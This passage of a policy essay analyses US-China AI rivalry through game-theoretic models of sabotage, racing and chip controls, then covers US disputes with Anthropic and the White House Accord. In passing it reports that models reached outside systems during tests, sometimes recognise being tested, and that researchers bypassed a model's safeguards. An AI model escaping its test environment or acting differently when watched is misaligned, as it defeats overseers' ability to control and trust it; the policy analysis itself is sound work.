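A newer RAND game, Breakwater, deals directly with attacks on a rival's AI. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's main questions: when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, and such a game can support little more. Players may find a route to war that analysts had overlooked,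 but they risk nothing themselves, so their choices are weak evidence of how often real leaders would take it.

### When cheaper attacks leave both sides worse off

MAIM's supporters prefer limited sabotage to war, and in Schram and Yoder's model the option of a limited response prevented war. But Peter Schram has also shown that making limited attacks easier to carry out can leave both sides worse off. In an invented example of how this could happen, the leader chooses whether to keep to agreed limits or race, and the follower then decides how to respond.

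| What happens | Leader gets | Follower gets if sabotage costs 4 | Follower gets if sabotage costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps to the limits, follower does nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leader keeps to the limits, follower sabotages | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Leader races, follower does nothing | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Leader races, follower sabotages | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Leader races, follower goes to war | 0 | 5 | 5 |

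When sabotage lowers the follower's payoff by 4, the follower does best to leave the leader alone if it keeps to the limits and go to war if it races. The leader therefore keeps to the limits, and both get 10. When sabotage lowers the follower's payoff by only 1, the follower prefers sabotage whatever the leader does. The leader then gets 7 if it keeps to the limits and 8 if it races, so it races, and the follower gets 7.

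Having sabotage as an alternative to war has removed the threat of war that kept the leader in check. It also means the follower can no longer credibly promise to leave a restrained leader alone. If the follower could make that promise binding, the leader would go back to keeping the limits and both would get 10 again. The example therefore supports MAIM's advice to tie threats of sabotage to particular kinds of dangerous conduct, but it also shows why a rival might not believe that sabotage would be limited to such conduct.

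The takeover of AISI's undefended test network suggests that AI is making some of these attacks take less effort. A state that could do something similar to a real datacentre might find it hard to justify holding back, even if its rival had kept its agreements.

### Riding out the shocks

Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternatives to MAIM. Mazarr's relies on mutual restraint and assurance as well as resilience. Mueller and David Frelinger proposed the AGI Rideout strategy, which focuses on surviving surprises without striking.

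The name "rideout" comes from nuclear history. In the 1950s the superpowers feared a surprise attack that could disarm them, so a government in a crisis might have felt it had to fire at once. By the late 1960s both had weapons that could survive a first strike, so they could wait. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), an interview about the strategy, Frelinger calls time an asset that governments should use well. He and Mueller compare the path to AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where a government has little control over the current and can't see far ahead, so its first task is to keep the boat upright.

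Besides resilience, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. They do not offer a way to win the race or slow it down.

Greater resilience on either side can make a preventive attack less worthwhile. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader will dominate it, which would mean a loss of 100, and that an attack has an 80% chance of preventing this. The attack would avert an expected loss of 0.5 × 100 × 0.8 = 40. If war would mean a loss of 30, attacking would be better than waiting. If the leader protected its datacentres well enough to cut the attack's chance of success to 50%, the attack would avert an expected loss of only 25. If the follower instead strengthened its own defences so that domination would mean a loss of 70,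 the attack would avert 28. Either change would make waiting the better choice, and neither requires the other government's agreement.

The Rideout strategy suits the problem of unverified capabilities because neither government needs to know what the other is building or intends. But it conflicts with MAIM over datacentres. MAIM works only while datacentres remain vulnerable, and Delaney notes that its supporters might choose not to give them the strongest available cybersecurity. Weaker security would also help thieves. Burdette and Demelash agree with the Rideout strategy on this point and recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating datacentres.

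Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening datacentres rapidly can look like escalation. A follower that relies on sabotage might attack before the work is finished. This risk is a reason to start early and proceed steadily, while few governments think superintelligence is close, but it does much less to justify leaving datacentres exposed permanently.

Resilience may also be hard to achieve, since AISI's test network fell despite its strong defences. Frelinger and Mueller expect AI to develop unevenly across fields, over a longer period than many people imagine. If a leader could instead gain total dominance within a few months, no realistic amount of hardening would protect the follower, and the case for early sabotage would be strongest.

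Chessen (2026), in *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, compares seven strategies, including deterrence, a moratorium and acceleration, and finds that each depends on an assumption nobody can yet check. He warns that committing too early or too late closes off options. A government that begins with resilience can still turn to sabotage if the evidence becomes more worrying, although by then its rival may have hardened its datacentres too.

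## Catching up, trade controls and coalitions

A government that wants to do more than watch a rival, but stop short of threatening it, can build up its own AI industry, deny the rival chips and equipment, or work with other countries. To compare these measures, it helps to ask how much the government would waste if the threat turned out to be small, how much it would lose by starting late, and how far it would provoke the rival. The first two questions are about option value. The third is harder to answer because it depends on how the rival interprets the measure.

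### The security dilemma

Steps one state takes to protect itself can make another state less safe. If the second state responds in kind, both may end up less secure, even though neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this security dilemma in a 1978 article. He argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A new fortress alarms a neighbour less than a new tank division does, because a fortress can't be used to invade.

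It is very hard to tell whether a government is building AI to keep up or to get ahead, because the same datacentre can serve either purpose. Two governments that only want to avoid falling behind may therefore push each other into spending more and taking greater risks.

### When it pays to race

Several models ask when two such governments would race and when they would hold back. In the simplest, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster, less safe one. One of them will develop AGI and get A, and the other will get B. If either goes faster, both lose c, the cost of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival goes faster still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Going faster alone is worthwhile if

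(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, so the left side is 16. If c is 10, a country gets 60 when both keep to the normal pace and 66 when it alone goes faster. Both therefore go faster and get 50 each, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, a country that goes faster alone gets only 46, so it is stable for both to keep to the normal pace. It is also stable for both to go faster, because a country that kept to the normal pace while its rival went faster would get 14 instead of 30. The countries then have a coordination problem, and each needs to know what the other will do.

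In this model, a country should race once its rival does, however large c is, because c is the same whether one country races or both do. Tan's cancellation effect works the same way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two reckless programmes were more dangerous than one.

Restraint is easier if the countries choose again in every round and AGI may be some way off. With c = 10 again, suppose each country threatens to race for good if the other does, and both paces earn the same until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that cheats gets 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 50 = 51.6 on average, less than the 60 from restraint. If the chance is 70%, it gets 61.2. The threat no longer deters cheating once AGI is more than 62.5% likely to arrive before the other side can respond. If a government proposes restraint only when AGI is close, neither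 side may have a reason to comply. Customers also pay more for better models, so racing probably earns more even before AGI arrives, which makes restraint harder.

Root is gloomier. In his first model, the United States and China both grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Repeated rounds, sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. To use invented numbers, if cooperation is worth 3 to each country and sabotaging a cooperative rival is worth 4, the shared danger must reduce the saboteur's payoff by more than 1 for cooperation to be stable.

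Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence endangers every state in it. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, they say, should also expect rivals to attack the project, developers to struggle to control the system, and whoever runs it to gain enough power to threaten democracy at home. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine.

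Much depends on valuing a solo win at 2. If it were worth 12, each state would race whatever the other did, and supporters of an American crash programme presumably think it is worth at least that much. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A government that cared only about survival would then go ahead.

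### When one side is ahead

Those models treat the two countries as equals, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), one is ahead. Each country either pauses or races towards superintelligence. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe costs C.

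The table applies their formulas to two cases, using their setting for states that are fairly sure what the technology requires. In the first, the rivals are level, and a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. In the second, the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

| Harm from a catastrophe (C) | Level rivals | Clear leader and follower |
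|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

For evenly matched rivals, a joint pause becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, and from 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. A clear leader pauses even if the follower races once C is above about 1.4, but the follower pauses too only when C is above 3.6. The 1.6 threshold would fall to 0.8 if the loser kept 30% of the prize, and would rise to about 2.9 if racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, even though racing would then also give less of an advantage.

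These thresholds are surprisingly low. Most people would say that human extinction is far more than twice as bad as winning a race is good, so by this model the United States and China should already be able to agree on a pause. Since they haven't, their leaders probably think the risk is well below 15%, doubt that superintelligence is near, or distrust each other. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes as signs that fear of losing control is growing, though a government can fund a safety institute and still race.

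### What a follower gains by catching up

A large economy wastes fairly little by catching up if the threat proves small, because businesses can use the chips and power stations anyway. Starting late is a much bigger problem. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a US government finding that new power lines take about ten years on average to plan, approve and build. China has prepared better in this respect. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity.

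Whether catching up makes a race more dangerous depends on how much both sides fear a catastrophe. In the table, when C is 5, a pause is certain while the follower is behind but depends on trust once it catches up. When C is 2, the follower races while it is behind, and a joint pause becomes possible once it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues and Gan both found that close rivals are the most dangerous, but neither studied a follower that refuses to pause because it is behind.

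Watching each other more closely does not always help evenly matched rivals trust each other enough to stop racing. *Racing to Ruin*, by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that destroys both businesses, as described in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026). Neither firm knows whether the other is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Getting news of a rival's decision faster can at first make stopping unstable, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Once the news is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

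In "Racing Toward Clarity", a chapter of the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues for faster AGI development, which she says could make the strategic balance more stable. In the earlier example of a system with uncertain military value, however, attack became more tempting once the uncertainty was gone, which suggests the opposite.

A follower might try to reassure its rival by building a strong AI industry without a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman think outsiders could distinguish such an industry from a superintelligence project. Their view was more plausible in 2024 than it is now, because the leading companies openly plan to automate AI research while selling ordinary products. OpenAI's chief executive has said the company aims to have a true automated researcher by March 2028.

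### Do chip controls buy time?

American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have given the United States a large advantage in AI computing power, but the controls have gaps. IFP estimates that the American side produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only about ten times as much as China does. Washington has approved some chip sales to China, smugglers supply other chips, and foundries such as TSMC and Samsung may be making chips for Chinese front companies. Chinese developers can also legally rent the best chips abroad. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which it considered the best Chinese model last summer, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

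Moonshot was not the first to do this. Finance.ua's *Китайские технологические гиганты переносят обучение ИИ-моделям за границу из-за санкций США*, which summarises a 2025 Financial Times report, says that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian datacentres owned by non-Chinese companies.

IFP thinks the tenfold advantage in computing power gives the United States a lead of about eight months. Stricter controls could increase the advantage to well over a hundredfold but would add only several months to the lead, because better training methods soon make up for a shortage of chips. These methods may be cutting the computing power needed for a given result at least tenfold a year.

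Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek, which trained its models in China, had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans. By late 2025 a team of Huawei engineers was working at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou, and the two companies were developing the next generation of Chinese AI chips. According to Finance.ua, other Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia chips for training but increasingly used domestic chips to run finished models.

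Whether controls are worthwhile therefore depends on when the danger arrives. Suppose they set China back eight months at once, but the investment they provoke recovers two months every year. Compared with where it would have been without controls, China is four months behind after two years, level after four, and four months ahead after six. On these numbers, a government should want the controls if it expects the critical period in 2027 or 2028, but not if it expects it in 2040.

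The evidence so far suggests that trade controls have delayed China's efforts to catch up. After four years of controls, China still produces a small fraction of the American side's computing power, and its datacentre at Horinger is far smaller than the largest American one. Controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason, because they also limit China's ability to make substitute chips. But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so nobody can say how much the controls spurred Huawei's progress.

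DeepSeek's stockpile shows what a government can lose by starting late. But acting early over a small threat can also do lasting harm, because customers who switch to Huawei may not come back, even if the government soon lifts the ban. The controls are also hard to present as purely defensive. Mild controls might serve as the limited containment that helps a government learn a rival's intentions. But IFP hopes that a set of measures including tighter controls could extend the American lead to more than two years, giving the United States time to manage the risks. The table supports this in part, since a clear leader has room to pause. But a longer lead also gives China less reason to pause too, unless it greatly fears a catastrophe.

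### Copying the leader's models

A follower with few chips can save work by distillation, or training its own model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since late 2024, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They said Moonshot, for example, used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

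The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and greatly shortens development. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents suggests that its benefits are more modest. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* reports that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does and that developers still need advanced chips. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, but warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

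Distillation therefore seems to help a follower stay close more than overtake. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. The estimate may be too high, because the industry wants the government's help against copying. Chip controls also make distillation less useful, because they limit the size of a follower's models, and a small model learns less from a large one. A developer could also keep its best models unreleased, but it would lose sales, and other governments would know even less about its capabilities.

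The dispute also shows how a defensive step can look hostile. The agencies advised American companies to protect their products by detecting suspicious accounts, sharing information and subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers. A Chinese embassy spokesperson nevertheless called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Embassies say such things routinely, so this is weak evidence of real alarm. But Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, and Washington announced further chip restrictions in November. Chinese leaders could easily see the advisory and the restrictions as one campaign.

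### What other countries can do

Few other governments can afford to compete at the frontier, and it might not help if more of them competed. Roussel and colleagues expect that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more contenders. Other countries have more influence as suppliers, hosts and inspectors than as competitors.

American controls on chipmaking equipment work only if allied manufacturers follow them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would have the administration negotiate with allied governments to close the remaining gaps in the controls, and act alone if that fails. The allies will have less to bargain with each year they wait, as China learns to make its own machines.

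Countries that host datacentres can refuse customers or require them to report what they are training, but each has a reason to leave this to others. Suppose five countries each earn 2 units a year by renting chips to Chinese developers, and each would gain 3 in safety if all five stopped. They would all be better off stopping together. But if only four stop, their customers can move to the fifth, which would then earn 10 by continuing and gain only 3 by stopping. A coalition would need to compensate the fifth country for stopping or penalise it for continuing. That is easier before a country has built an industry around these customers, but Singapore and Malaysia already have fast-growing datacentre clusters.

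Testing and inspection are less divisive. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work with each other and with China on guidelines for automated research and ways to verify agreements. Inspectors would need third countries' help anyway, because American and Chinese developers both use chips there. Even if the threat turns out to be small, the institutes will still be useful for testing the models that their countries' hospitals and banks use.

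Such work takes years of practice, so a government that waits for a crisis will have to rely on what Washington or Beijing tells it. It can't delay building its own defences either. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models anyone can download trail the frontier by about eight months, while AI's cyber skills double roughly every five months. After an American breakthrough, a country that isn't building frontier models has perhaps eight months before attackers everywhere have similar capabilities.

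### Preparing without committing

In August 2026 IFP proposed 23 "low-regret" policies for the United States, meaning steps that would be worth taking even if automated AI research proved harmless. It wants each policy to meet five criteria:

1. It restricts only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm.
2. It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
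4. It does not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It does not create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Several of the proposals fit these criteria well. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Others are to strengthen cyber defences and build a datacentre that outsiders could verify. CAISI would also plan how to move chips and researchers from the riskiest work to safety research or ordinary products if AI crossed a dangerous threshold, such as a practical AI attack on a cipher like RSA. Nobody would have to promise to carry out the plans, so the government would gain time and could still decide whether to use them.

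The package also includes tighter chip controls, more spying on Chinese AI companies and a longer American lead, which are harder to call low-regret. They would put China at a disadvantage however cautious it was, which fits poorly with the fourth criterion. None of the five criteria covers how a rival would interpret the policy. For instance, American intelligence agencies would find out where China keeps its AI chips and what it does with them, and this information, like that from inspections, would also help a saboteur.

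Preparation can also go wrong at home. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the proposals, that they are not certain slowing AI research would do more good than harm, especially if the government regulated badly. Their fifth criterion is meant to prevent abuse, but it can't bind a later administration, which would inherit the thresholds and the plans for moving chips and could use them to favour some companies.

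IFP admits a similar problem with verification technology, which foreign governments may trust less if the US government helped develop it, but it would accept that for the sake of speed. This seems a mistake for any device that Chinese officials would have to rely on, because they would probably insist on testing it from scratch. Inviting Chinese engineers to help design the devices would take longer at first but might save time overall. American officials could also keep that work separate from the chip controls, so that a dispute over Nvidia's sales wouldn't end it.

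## When the developer is a company under the government's own law

In the models of earlier sections, no authority can enforce promises between the two sides or make either side reveal what it is hiding. A government dealing with a company on its own territory has courts and inspectors for that purpose. It can require a licence, demand documents, set conditions when it buys the company's products or, in an emergency, take control of the company. Most of this is ordinary regulation, so "balancing" may be the wrong word for it.

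### What a government can do at home

The commitment problem is milder with a domestic company because courts can enforce its promises. In the two-year example of a shift in power, a peaceful settlement failed because the leader could take 0.8 in the second year instead of the 0.5 that the settlement allowed. A contract with a penalty above 0.3 would remove that temptation. If courts enforced the contract only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 0.6.

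Hidden capability is also a less serious problem, because a government can punish a company for giving it false records, and an employee who reports a secret project to a regulator isn't betraying the country. Each of these advantages has limits, though.

| What the government wants | From a foreign rival | From a company at home | What limits it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| To learn hidden facts | Spying or negotiated inspections | Legal demands for records and access | Officials may not understand what they find |
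| To make a promise binding | Threats of retaliation | Contracts, fines and licences | Courts may rule against the government |
| To stop dangerous work | Sabotage or war | An order to stop | The government may need the company's models |
| To slow development | The government gains on its rival | The country may lose its lead | Foreign developers carry on |

A government's dependence on a company can grow quickly. Suppose a defence ministry gets 10 units of benefit from the leading company's models and would get 7 from the next-best supplier's. The ministry would lose 3 units by dropping the leading company. If the company pulled so far ahead that the alternative provided only 2 units, the ministry would lose 8, and the company could demand much more. A lead can therefore shift power within a country as well as between countries.

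Even then, the police could reach the company's staff, bank accounts and many of its datacentres. The term "balancing" fits if a company could safely ignore a court order, as in Segal's scenario of a laboratory that uses superintelligence to seize power. No company seems close to that in late 2026. A government can begin a mild form of balancing long before then by keeping several suppliers, so that none becomes indispensable.

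### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute that led the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked for the contractual right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would designate it a security risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon made the designation formal on 3 March.

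The government's evidence was thin, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements, in which officials warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the government did not rebut this. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new model before using it.

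According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), government lawyers replied that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware. This worry is reasonable, since models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, but it applies to every developer's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's models were no riskier than others, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

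Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a better case for the government. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the armed forces, even if it never sabotages anything. The obvious remedy, though, is to buy from someone else. Lin found that the Pentagon was free to do so and had not explained why ordinary purchasing rules were inadequate. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

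On 27 August Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions but held that the second law does not require a bad motive. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might build in more. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. The dissenting judge, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, thought the law did not cover a contractor's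 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts were partly answering different questions. Lin asked whether anyone had reason to expect sabotage, while the appeals court asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task. A fear of refusal is easier to justify, because Anthropic said it wanted some tasks refused. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) lists the case as continuing in November.

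A court that cancels an order can't easily restore the customers a company lost because of it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. The government learned little about Claude in the process. It audited the Anthropic technology it already had and did not tell Lin's court that it had found anything wrong. It did learn that Anthropic would rather lose contracts than give up the two restrictions. This is a costly signal of Anthropic's sincerity, but it also gives a general who wants a model without restrictions a reason to choose another supplier.

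The episode also showed how much the government wanted Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon official who had written the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. Some officials may instead have distrusted Anthropic but had no equally good substitute for Mythos.

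### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected defenders of computer networks. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both versions off for everyone.

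The government was acting on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

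Anthropic retested and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the withdrawal denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders have to rely mostly on its account. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

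An order that the government can lift may be justified on weaker evidence than one it can't, but it should still be proportionate. Suppose that a bypass, if serious, does 30 units of harm a day. Withdrawing the model causes a loss of 2 units a day because people can't use it. Blocking only the suspicious kind of request causes a loss of 0.5 units a day and prevents 80% of the harm. The invented figures below are average losses per day.

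| Chance that the bypass is serious | Leave the model running | Block the suspicious requests | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 40% | 12 | 2.9 | 2 |

Withdrawal is the best choice only if the chance is above 25%. Even then, it should last only until someone has tested the bypass. The loss would be 6 units after three days and 36 after eighteen.

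Anthropic eventually trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Whether it could have done so without a withdrawal depends partly on whether anyone asked it to. On 18 June, four members of the House from both parties asked the Commerce Department whether anyone had, and whether officials had tested other companies' models by the same standard (US House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

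The government cleared Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. The order was reversible, but some of its effects may last. In a US Senate letter (2026), five senators warned that allies and customers who can't predict whether they will keep access may turn to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the withdrawal. That is better evidence of what investors expected than of how customers behaved.

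The government ended the episode better informed. Anthropic promised it earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, but objected to making such a process "the long-term default", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Kessler said that companies now know the government has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't share it voluntarily before release.

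This pressure may also discourage companies from reporting problems, since a researcher who finds a small flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to report it if the report could lead to a worldwide shutdown. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) points out that the government had no trusted way to check one technology company's claim about another. He wants Congress to create a review agency with a range of emergency powers, so that officials have options between doing nothing and a shutdown. In the table, the intermediate measure is best for any chance between about 2% and 25%, which supports his proposal.

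The government's legal power to issue the order was also open to question. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives the model's files. The rule cited in the order concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, yet the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Anthropic complied at once instead of waiting for a court to decide. A government can move much faster against a domestic company than against a foreign state, but it may not learn until afterwards whether it acted legally.

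### When developers ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, pressure to slow AI development came from the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for pacing development so that safeguards could keep up. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then a global arrangement that includes authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of AI, or that one person or company could gain too much power through it. Trump refused to slow down because he did not want to lose the American lead over China.

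A government is well placed to solve the companies' part of this problem. Suppose two companies each get 6 if both pace themselves and 3 if both race. A company that races alone gets 8 and leaves the other with 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. A fine of more than 2 for racing would make pacing the better choice for each company, and both would end up with 6.

The fine would not bind a Chinese developer, and Amodei accepts that Chinese projects could overtake American companies if those companies slowed by more than their lead. He therefore also wants tighter chip controls, which would lengthen the lead. He thinks a global agreement would need either strong verification or terms narrow enough that cheating would bring no decisive military gain. A ban on certain dangerous uses would be easier to agree on than a limit on how fast AI improves itself, and a broad limit on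 the pace of AI would be harder still.

The government could have learned something from these appeals, because the people making them know more about unreleased models than officials do. But a company gives up little by asking for rules that bind everyone, and such rules can favour established companies over newcomers. An offer to accept evaluators immediately, whatever competitors did, would be better evidence of sincerity. Trump can reverse his refusal at any time, but doing so wouldn't undo the progress developers make in the meantime. OpenAI's later proposal for limits based on how well a model predicts text would face the same difficulty with China, as well as problems of measurement.

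### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after that debate, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models had reached outside systems during tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: technical monitoring of the models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves.

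The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold a meeting of the board committee.

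The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't name a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditors, who report to its board. The government may never see their findings unless it asks for them.

The accord gives the government much less information than its legal powers would allow it to get, and both the companies and the government can reverse it very easily. Its main value is in preparing auditors, who after a year inside a laboratory will know what to look for if Congress later makes audits compulsory. The accord itself says that compulsory audits may eventually make sense. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as some forecasters expect, a year may be too long to wait. Requiring companies to send the audit reports to CAISI would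 commit the government to little and give it information to act on sooner.

### How it looks from abroad

A foreign government has none of these powers. It can't subpoena Anthropic, and a French or Japanese ministry that used Fable 5 in June lost access because of an order it had no part in. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) notes that the ban explicitly covered the nationals of allied countries. Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by controlling parts of their own AI supply. The June order gave them another reason to try, though few of them can replace a frontier model.

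For a rival, the more important question is whether the American government commands the country's laboratories. Suppose a Chinese analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that it could take command of them in a crisis. She would expect a worldwide shutdown within hours of an order 80% of the time if the government had that power, and 30% of the time if it didn't. The June withdrawal was such a shutdown, so it would raise her estimate to 73%. A ruling like Lin's would then lower it to 57%, if she thought such a ruling was twice as likely when the government lacked that power. The appeals court's decision would raise it again.

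Foreign governments can see mobilisation in measures that a country's own citizens regard as caution. When the Commerce Department relaxed its order, American organisations were the first to regain access to the less restricted model. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the accord's deadlines, and the Pentagon's head of research is a vice chair. An American voter may take this as a sign that serious people are supervising the companies, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the intelligence services and the armed forces now have a say in how the laboratories run.

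Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits that reading too. If the government took over a laboratory to keep it safe, it would remove the danger that the company might misuse its systems, but it would also put those systems in the hands of a state with an army. A rival that had given some weight to the company's independence would then have to raise its estimate of the chance of domination.

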